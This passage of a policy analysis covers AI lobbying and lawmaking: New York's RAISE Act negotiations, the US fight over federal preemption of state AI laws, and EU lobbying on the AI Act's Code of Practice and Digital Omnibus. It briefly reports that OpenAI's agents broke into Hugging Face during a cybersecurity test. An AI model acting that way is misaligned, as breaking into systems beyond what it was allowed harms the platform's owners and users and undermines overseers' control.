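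Under the contest model, SB 53 looks like a compromise in which the weaker side got little beyond disclosure. Anthropic's support is also consistent with narrow self-interest. Leading developers already published safety policies, so requiring everyone to do so requires little new work from them and binds their competitors.

### The RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, later the main target of the Leading the Future super PAC, sponsored New York's bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that posed certain severe risks and let the state impose fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses.

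The industry had a second chance to change the bill after it passed, because a New York governor can offer to sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul had until the end of the year to act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) reports that she proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. Her opening offer copied SB 53 nearly word for word. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what the sponsors won back.

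| Clause | Passed in June | Hochul's offer | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | An incident, or belief that a threat is imminent | A definite incident | An incident, or reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Unsafe models | No release | No ban | A warning in the safety plan |
| Who has the full duties | Set by computing cost | Set by revenue | Revenue above $500 million |
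| Largest fine | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

After the change from computing cost to revenue, a startup that raises billions of dollars and trains a very powerful model but earns almost nothing would escape the full duties. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in companies like that.

New York's final AI safety law also adopted a small edit made to California's. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute had praised New York's June bill because it made companies report stolen model weights before anyone was hurt. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the final law counts such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. California adopted that wording on September 5, 2025, and nobody has taken credit for it. Lobbying on the first state's law can therefore affect the second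 state's law too, and benefit companies that lobbied in neither.

The sponsors said they won despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). That is plausible, but it is the winning side's account. New York's lobbyists report their pay and the bills they worked on, but again they do not divide the pay among bills, so the register could not confirm a sum for the RAISE Act. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul for aligning the law with California's, while Gounardes called it the strongest in the country. Both can be right, since California's SB 53 was the only comparable law.

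Culpepper's argument about quiet politics fits all three bills better than Olson's does. The industry lost public votes by wide margins but did well when a committee deliberated in secret and when a governor negotiated privately with sponsors. Advocates also used these closed stages, and the 72-hour rule came back during one of them.

### What happened next

Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, delaying the law's start to January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September and opened registration for developers on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so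 the public will not see them.

Wilson thought that laws of this kind usually need a scandal or a disaster to pass. One came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen 2026) quotes the company's wish to "expand safeguards". The request may be sincere, but it was also useful to a company that could expect an investigation.

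SB 1047 would probably have treated the break-in more strictly. Its June 2024 draft gave developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. New York's clause on loss of control applies only if someone dies or is hurt, although another clause might cover a break-in.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). One of the claims is public nuisance (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). That doctrine is centuries older than any AI law, so the state does not need SB 53, with its $1 million fines, to make the claim.

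Outside audits returned to state legislation in 2026. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed would have started them in 2026. Illinois legislators usually finish their session in May, so the break-in probably did not influence their audit clause. California enacted a weaker law, SB 813, in September. It lets the state certify independent evaluators but does not require any developer to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut started a pilot with up to five evaluators, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

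Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, and a Republican introduced Michigan's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these bills with the enacted laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. In September, Hochul raised a stricter idea, saying New York could require an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. SB 1047 had included such a requirement two years earlier. Whether any of these state rules survive depends partly on Congress and the White House, which have tried to override them.

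## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

AI companies that lose a fight over a state law can ask Congress to override it. They asked twice in 2025, and Congress refused both times. President Trump then tried to achieve part of what they wanted by executive order, while the bills in Congress grew narrower with almost every draft. As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws.

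### A clause in the tax bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to their party's tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years, with a few exceptions, such as laws that made AI easier to deploy. The clause contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

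OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing senators to back the ban. The tax bill suited them because a special budget procedure let it pass the Senate by a simple majority. It was also about a thousand pages long, and most public debate about it was over taxes and Medicaid.

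The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22. Members voted on the whole package, so the count is a poor measure of support for the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote twelve days later that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no because of it, a change that would have defeated the bill.

By then the clause was no longer obscure. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups also opposed it, as did safety advocates such as Encode, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, music organizations and the Teamsters. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, attacked the clause on his podcast. Most of this opposition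 cost very little. Industry was not united behind the clause, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had to rewrite the clause because the budget procedure allows only provisions that affect federal money. His version required states to observe the moratorium to get a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure. Critics thought the wording also put at risk the money states expected from an existing $42 billion broadband program.

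On June 29 Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. The moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents replied that companies would use the burden test to attack the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in offering an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1, with Cruz voting in favor and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, against.

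### How close the vote really was

Deleting the clause required 51 votes. If all 47 Democrats and allied independents were in favor, four Republicans had to join them. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had all publicly criticized the moratorium, so the outcome depended on perhaps one or two more senators. Cruz was probably unsure of a majority for his own text, since he agreed to a compromise that halved the moratorium and added exceptions.

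Once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, Republicans who still favored preemption had nothing to gain by voting for it. They would have angered their governors and attorneys general for a clause that was going to fail, during an all-night session on a bill their leaders wanted passed by July 4. Most of the 99-to-1 margin therefore probably came from senators joining the side that was already winning. There is no record of how senators would have voted a day or two earlier, when the compromise was alive, and a narrow win for the industry seems possible.

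The better-funded side lost, which Olson's theory helps explain. Preemption looks like client politics, but it also takes power from state officials, who are few and have a lot to lose. Taxpayers already pay for their offices and national associations. Copyright owners and performers were also organized, and had particular influence with a senator from Tennessee. The companies' allies would not risk their tax bill for an AI clause.

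The companies' lobbying may still have had some effect, since the clause passed a committee and the House before most people noticed it. The clause failed once the issue became prominent, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict. Leading the Future launched in August, less than two months after the vote. The timing suggests the defeat pushed its donors toward open spending, although Fairshake's record in 2024 had already given them a reason to try it.

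### The defense bill

In November, Republicans again tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws by circulating new legislative language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump publicly endorsed the idea, and Leading the Future's network announced a $10 million campaign for a national law.

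Opponents mostly repeated what had worked in the summer. Thirty-six attorneys general and more than 280 state legislators signed new letters, and Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected again. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption. The final text did not include it, and neither chamber voted on the question.

The plan also needed the support of at least seven Senate Democrats because the defense bill, unlike the tax bill, required 60 votes. The plan's sponsors had no federal safeguards to offer them in return. Every serious House proposal since then has paired preemption with duties for developers.

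### Orders, lawsuits and a threat

When the defense bill attempt collapsed, the industry's supporters had lost in Congress twice in six months. Days later, on December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order directs the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

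However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, made that objection within days and has repeated it at each later step. The order can only lead to lawsuits, withhold money and direct agencies to issue legal opinions, and a court may reject any of these.

Federal threats can affect state legislation before a court rules on them. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the risk of losing broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for naming the laws it considered onerous. The threat did not deter legislators generally, as members of both parties introduced more AI bills in 2026 than before.

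Colorado's case is harder to interpret. The state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have led the state to replace the law, but legislators had already postponed the original in 2025, months before Trump's order, and Polis had doubts about it from the start.

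In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced its law. EPIC said the agency has no power to preempt state law.

### One fortnight in June

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own recommendations, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lobbyists, who had focused on the White House for more than a year, then turned to the lawmakers who could pass or kill the plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026). Senator Blackburn had released a competing draft bill that would let state attorneys general keep enforcing child-protection rules and make developers liable for harm from defective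 systems, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026).

The difference between the two branches was clearest in early June. On June 4, six House members published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had favored the 2025 moratorium, led the group with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. After months of negotiation, they had produced only a draft for comment.

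Trump had signed another executive order a few days earlier. It created what it called a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not require licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their launch. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

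No bill in Congress had come close to taking a company's best products off the market, as the government's order to Anthropic did. Political spending did not prevent the order. Anthropic had already made its first gift to Public First Action, and it spent more on federal lobbying in the second quarter than in any earlier one. Some of the lobbying money may have gone toward getting the models back, but outsiders can't tell whether it shortened the wait. OpenAI's president and his wife had given heavily to Trump's super PAC, and the government restricted OpenAI too, but by request rather than by order. Two companies are too few to show whether the gift explains the gentler treatment.

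When a few officials decide policy, a company has far fewer people to persuade but also fewer places to appeal if they turn against it. Congress is slow both to help companies and to hurt them. The administration did the industry a large favor in December and hurt one of its leading companies in June, and outsiders have almost no record of how it made either decision.

### From a moratorium to a floor

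The House draft met resistance from the groups that had beaten the moratorium. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, part of another on labeling AI content, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office wrote that the safety laws would be "federalized", though the bill did not distinguish this from preemption.

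Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brad Carson, who leads both that group and Public First Action, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a regulatory floor into a ceiling. The industry group NetChoice broadly supported the House draft bill but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

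Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table shows each version of the preemption clause.

| Text | Duration | State laws it would block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| House tax bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Nearly all laws regulating AI | Passed the House |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | 5 years | The same, except some laws on child safety and likeness, in states taking certain broadband money | Deleted, 99 to 1 |
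| House discussion draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws specifically regulating model development | Rewritten |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No expiry in the sponsors' summary | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Sent to committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Not stated | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Proposed |

The FRONTIER Act would impose stronger duties than the state laws it would displace. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The very largest developers would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety work continuously. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's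 SB 53 caps them at $1 million. Like New York's law, the bill leaves a gap by not covering companies with little revenue, though its revenue threshold is one-tenth of New York's.

The bill also offers developers protection from a repeat of the events of June. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and the company could go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, though an export-control order with a different justification might still be legal.

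The narrower clause changed several groups' minds. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, and the consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed it. These groups had far less money for lobbying than the companies, but the sponsors wanted their support and gave up much of the preemption clause to get it. The stated targets no longer include the training-data and labeling laws. This is the closest federal parallel to the traceable edits in SB 1047, though here the industry's critics got the changes.

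It is unclear what "new" means in the sponsors' summary, which describes a ban on "new" obligations for developers but lists three existing state laws as its targets. The length of the ban is also unclear. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill would preempt development laws for three years, which matches the June draft better than the summary.

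On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reports. A federal floor works like the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed but not undercut. Companies would still face different rules in different states, so they would lose most of what they wanted from preemption. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for instance, a state requires faster incident reports but the federal law requires stricter audits.

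### Why Congress passed no AI safety law

The Hugging Face break-in in July should have helped the FRONTIER Act, if Wilson was right about disasters. By mid-September, leaders of AI companies were issuing grim public warnings. Seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House urged their leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Senators were working on several other bills, including one from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test advanced models and a lighter one that John Thune, the majority leader, was writing with Amy Klobuchar. But the opportunity to act before the election was nearly gone, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found only one AI measure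 with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms, a relatively weak bill on electricity costs.

Critics of the industry tend to blame its money for the stalled bills, and their strongest evidence is where the bills stopped. According to the September letter, committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills, so much of the blockage came later, when party leaders decide what gets a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could "self-regulate", and Trump called the talk of danger a "hoax". Technology executives had given very large sums to Trump and his projects, but if those gifts had shaped his views, roll-call votes would not show it.

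But the industry's main request, preemption, also failed. Its money did not control Congress, which dropped even a five-year version from a bill that needed only Republican votes. In September, Republican leaders were more hostile to regulation than some of the companies. Johnson told executives who had asked for guardrails that they did not need the government to slow them down. The June draft was the most developed federal safety proposal at the time, but safety advocates bought advertisements against its override of state laws. The fight over preemption, with safety groups and some Democrats on one side, made a safety law harder to pass.

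The other explanation is that Congress rarely passes anything. Nearly all the energy bills in Kang's study failed, and AI money isn't needed to explain why a bill introduced in late July of an election year had not passed by November. Congress's low passage rate also accounts for the failures on both sides, which AI money does not. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Congress does pass some technology laws. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, shows one enacted by August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. The House passed it 409 to 2, with support from Melania Trump and large technology companies. In July 2025, the same month the Senate dropped the AI moratorium, Congress finished passing the stablecoin law that the crypto industry wanted.

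Congress can evidently act when its leaders and the president agree and the opponents are weak. On AI safety, President Trump was opposed, Speaker Johnson saw no need for a law, and supporters disagreed about preempting state laws. Those obstacles are enough to explain the inaction even if lobbying had no effect, and the ordinary difficulty of passing a bill explains more of the record than industry money does. Money could still have contributed by influencing what Trump and Johnson wanted, but the only evidence for that is that they received it and held views the donors liked. Johnson's stated reason was the race with China, which many people cite without being paid.

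The new Congress will make it a little easier to tell why AI safety bills die without a vote. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so leaders who say they want an AI law will decide what reaches the floor, while the lobbyists and most of the donors will stay the same. If the bills still die, calendar pressure and Republican leaders will no longer be good explanations.

### After the midterms

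The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and its sponsors have been rewriting it since. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. A Democratic majority will not give the industry a moratorium without safeguards, but it cannot impose safeguards alone, because Trump can veto them and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to push Democrats toward lighter rules, though it could just as well result in no law.

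Deadlock in Congress suited AI companies when few states had AI laws, but it suits them less each year. Executive orders have slowed a few states, but the main duties in New York's and Illinois's safety laws will start within about a year of each other unless Congress or a court intervenes. Companies that want a single set of national rules now need a new federal statute, and Democrats want more in exchange for one than they did in the summer of 2025.

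## Lobbying and AI law in the European Union

While Congress argued over whether to write national AI rules, the European Union passed a comprehensive law, the AI Act of 2024. It then amended the Act in July 2026, before many of its duties had taken effect. Companies lobbied hard on both the Act and the amendment without anything like a super PAC.

National laws govern most campaign finance in the European Union. Germany lets companies give parties unlimited sums, while France bans corporate donations. The European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, is not directly elected. Voters in most member states choose members of the European Parliament from party lists, so an advertisement attacking one legislator would be much less useful than in an American primary.

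The EU also pays part of the running costs of some groups that lobby it, such as the consumer federation BEUC. Public funding carries its own political risks. In 2025, conservative members of the European Parliament attacked grants to environmental groups that had lobbied for green laws.

### The Transparency Register

Lobbyists enter their details in the Transparency Register, which the Commission, the Parliament and the Council (the body of national governments) run together. No law requires lobbyists to join, but senior Commission officials do not meet those who haven't. Companies report their yearly lobbying budgets as ranges, such as €500,000 to €599,999, and Meta reports "€10 million or more". These budgets include indirect work such as studies, and American lobbying reports leave out much of this indirect work.

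Since September 2021, organizations that call themselves non-commercial have not had to report a lobbying budget and instead give their total budget and main funders. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns and makes grants in many countries, so its total budget would greatly overstate what it spends in Brussels. As a result, nobody can total the lobbying spending of civil society or safety advocates and compare it with the industry's.

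Two campaign groups that want stricter lobbying rules, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, keep a daily copy of the register. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) emphasizes companies that declare too little. The European Biogas Association, for instance, declared a budget below €100,000 but listed €156,000 in payments to consultants.

But most of the known errors in the register are overstatements. After the groups complained in 2025, corrections to the register totaled €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that was added to declared budgets, and the other 95 percent came from reducing or deleting entries. The groups also excluded 16 of the 189 largest declarations from their 2026 figures as implausibly high. The entries of well-known companies with Brussels offices are probably more reliable than the register as a whole, and any errors in them are probably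 understatements.

Officials also publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists. These lists include the participants and a short subject line, but little about what either side asked for. According to figures from the news service Table.Media, quoted by LobbyControl, companies accounted for 40 percent of meetings with commissioners' staff in 2025, business associations for 29 percent, and nonprofits for 16 percent. The nonprofit share was 22 percent under the previous Commission.

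Comparisons of lobbying meetings over time need care because the disclosure rules have changed. The campaigners found 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of Parliament in the current term, compared with one in the whole previous term. But far-right parties won more seats in 2024, and all members have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists only since late 2023.

### What the digital industry declares

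The digital industry's declared annual lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, while the European Parliament has 720 members.

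A newer, smaller figure of €73 million covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that each declared at least €1 million as of May 2026. It is up 58 percent since 2020. The table shows the lower end of each band in millions of euros. The 2020 figures come from subtracting the increases LobbyControl reports.

| Company | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4.25 | 10 or more |
| Amazon | 1.75 | 9 |
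| Apple | 2 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 7 |
| Qualcomm | 1.25 | 4.5 |

Meta declares less than half as much lobbying spending in Brussels as it reported in Washington in 2025, although the European definition of lobbying is broader. Both figures cover all subjects, not only AI.

Some funders of the American AI safety movement also pay for work on European rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving supported *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the AI Act. Two of its three authors work at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit.

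### Rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes a push by large technology companies, with support from major member states, to limit these rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect.

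The compromise kept binding duties but left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. One that refuses to sign has to prove that its own methods work equally well (Nemitz and Oueslati, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the Code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers, alleges that companies had much better access to the experts than anyone else. About 30 model developers, 15 of them American, could attend private workshops with the chairs. The other 350 or so organizations attended large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not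 speak or type comments. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third of three drafts, when participants heard that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesman replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same channels, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with developer-only workshops. A better defense is that the Code tells developers what to do, and they know best what is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google had complained, correctly, that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

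The campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that helped run the process, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award, and a think tank in the consortium had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and summarized comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read but no vote on the text.

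Changes between drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are better evidence of lobbying's influence than companies' access to the drafting process. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The final Code requires these developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but discrimination did not return to the mandatory list.

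On copyright, the second draft required "due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. Companies objected, and the third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to get information. The final text was somewhat stricter than the third draft. According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, developers must act on rights holders' complaints within a reasonable time and warn users of open-source models against infringement.

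Civil society groups disagreed about copyright. The European Writers' Council wanted much tougher rules, while COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for wider access to culture, opposed measures that would have forced developers to filter outputs resembling protected works. AI companies also opposed the earliest version of those measures, and the drafters dropped them. Developers' support for a change is therefore not always evidence that they caused it.

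Developers could also bargain without spending money by threatening not to sign the Code, because the Commission wanted well-known signatories. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that officials had come to judge the Code's success by its signatures, and that in the last weeks the Commission gave a few American companies exclusive access to the latest version. Both want a strict Code, and Nemitz is a former Commission director.

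The experts published the final Code on July 10, 2025. Industry groups still called it too restrictive, while civil society groups called it too deferential, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta did not. The US government had pressed the Commission to pause the Act, but the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

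### The Digital Omnibus

An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus in two parts, one on AI and one mainly on data. The AI part became law first. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it was the first set of formal amendments to the AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

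*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposal with the industry's written requests. The table also shows what happened afterward. DigitalEurope, Dot Europe, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) are trade groups with large American technology companies among their members.

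| Issue | Industry's request | Commission's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems | Begin at least 12 months after standards or guidance appear (CCIA, DigitalEurope); pause the Act (Meta) | Begin when standards are ready, with a final deadline | Fixed dates: December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products |
| Registering systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | End the duty (DigitalEurope, Dot Europe) | Duty deleted | Member states put it back in their negotiating position |
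| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Allow it for all AI systems (Google, ITI) | Allowed | Allowed where "strictly necessary" |
| Computing threshold for the strictest rules on general-purpose models | Raise it (CCIA) | No change | No change |

The proposal does resemble what companies requested, but this method tends to exaggerate their influence. It starts from the changes the Commission made and looks for companies that had asked for them, so it leaves out requests that failed. For example, CCIA complained that the Commission had neither raised the computing threshold nor fixed the "problematic wording" on copyright outside the EU, according to Al Jazeera's *EU moves to ease AI, privacy rules amid pressure from Big Tech* (2025). The campaigners also concede that insurers, not technology companies, probably did most to weaken one of the data rules. Apple, DigitalEurope and several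 other organizations have rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about their lobbying, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

The Commission heard mostly from business. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and 9 civil-society organizations among the 138 attendees at the five "reality check" workshops the Commission held while drafting. Meta had also organized an open letter, "EU needs AI", in the name of European business. At least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners. The letter fits Trumbull's account of companies claiming to speak for a wider public.

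Civil-society groups wanted lawmakers to reject the package, which Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) called an unprecedented rollback of online rights. The groups failed to stop the delay, but Parliament and the Council made the AI law stricter than the proposal in several places. Companies must still take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI. Lawmakers also cut the extra time for labeling AI-generated content from six months to three, according to the Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*.

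Lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without consent, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

### Why the duties slipped

In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies, but without one it has to guess and may be fined if it guesses wrong.

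The lateness had some connection to industry. According to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), more than half of the 143 members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. Nobody has shown that they slowed the work on purpose, and member states, not companies, were responsible for the missing authorities. Late standards would probably have forced some delay even without lobbying, but they do not explain why the law also takes machinery out of the Act's direct reach, a change that mainly helps manufacturers.

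Worries about competitiveness affected many EU rules besides those on AI. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, named the AI Act and data protection among the rules holding Europe back. National leaders then called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission proposed ten omnibus packages, on subjects from pesticides to sustainability reporting. European companies also wanted relief, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but proposed a delay four months later. France and Germany had backed a 12-month postponement and got 16 months for most high-risk systems.

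American pressure was open and sometimes crude. President Trump threatened tariffs over European fines on American companies, and a Meta lobbyist said the company would enlist his help when it felt "discriminated against". If that pressure had shaped the omnibus, we would expect the clearest changes in the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. Lawmakers left those rules nearly intact and delayed duties that also fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers. Late standards and worries about competitiveness explain those choices better. The pressure may have worked elsewhere. LobbyControl cites reports that in March 2026 the Commission's president postponed a €1 billion fine on Google to avoid American retaliation.

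### Influence without super PACs

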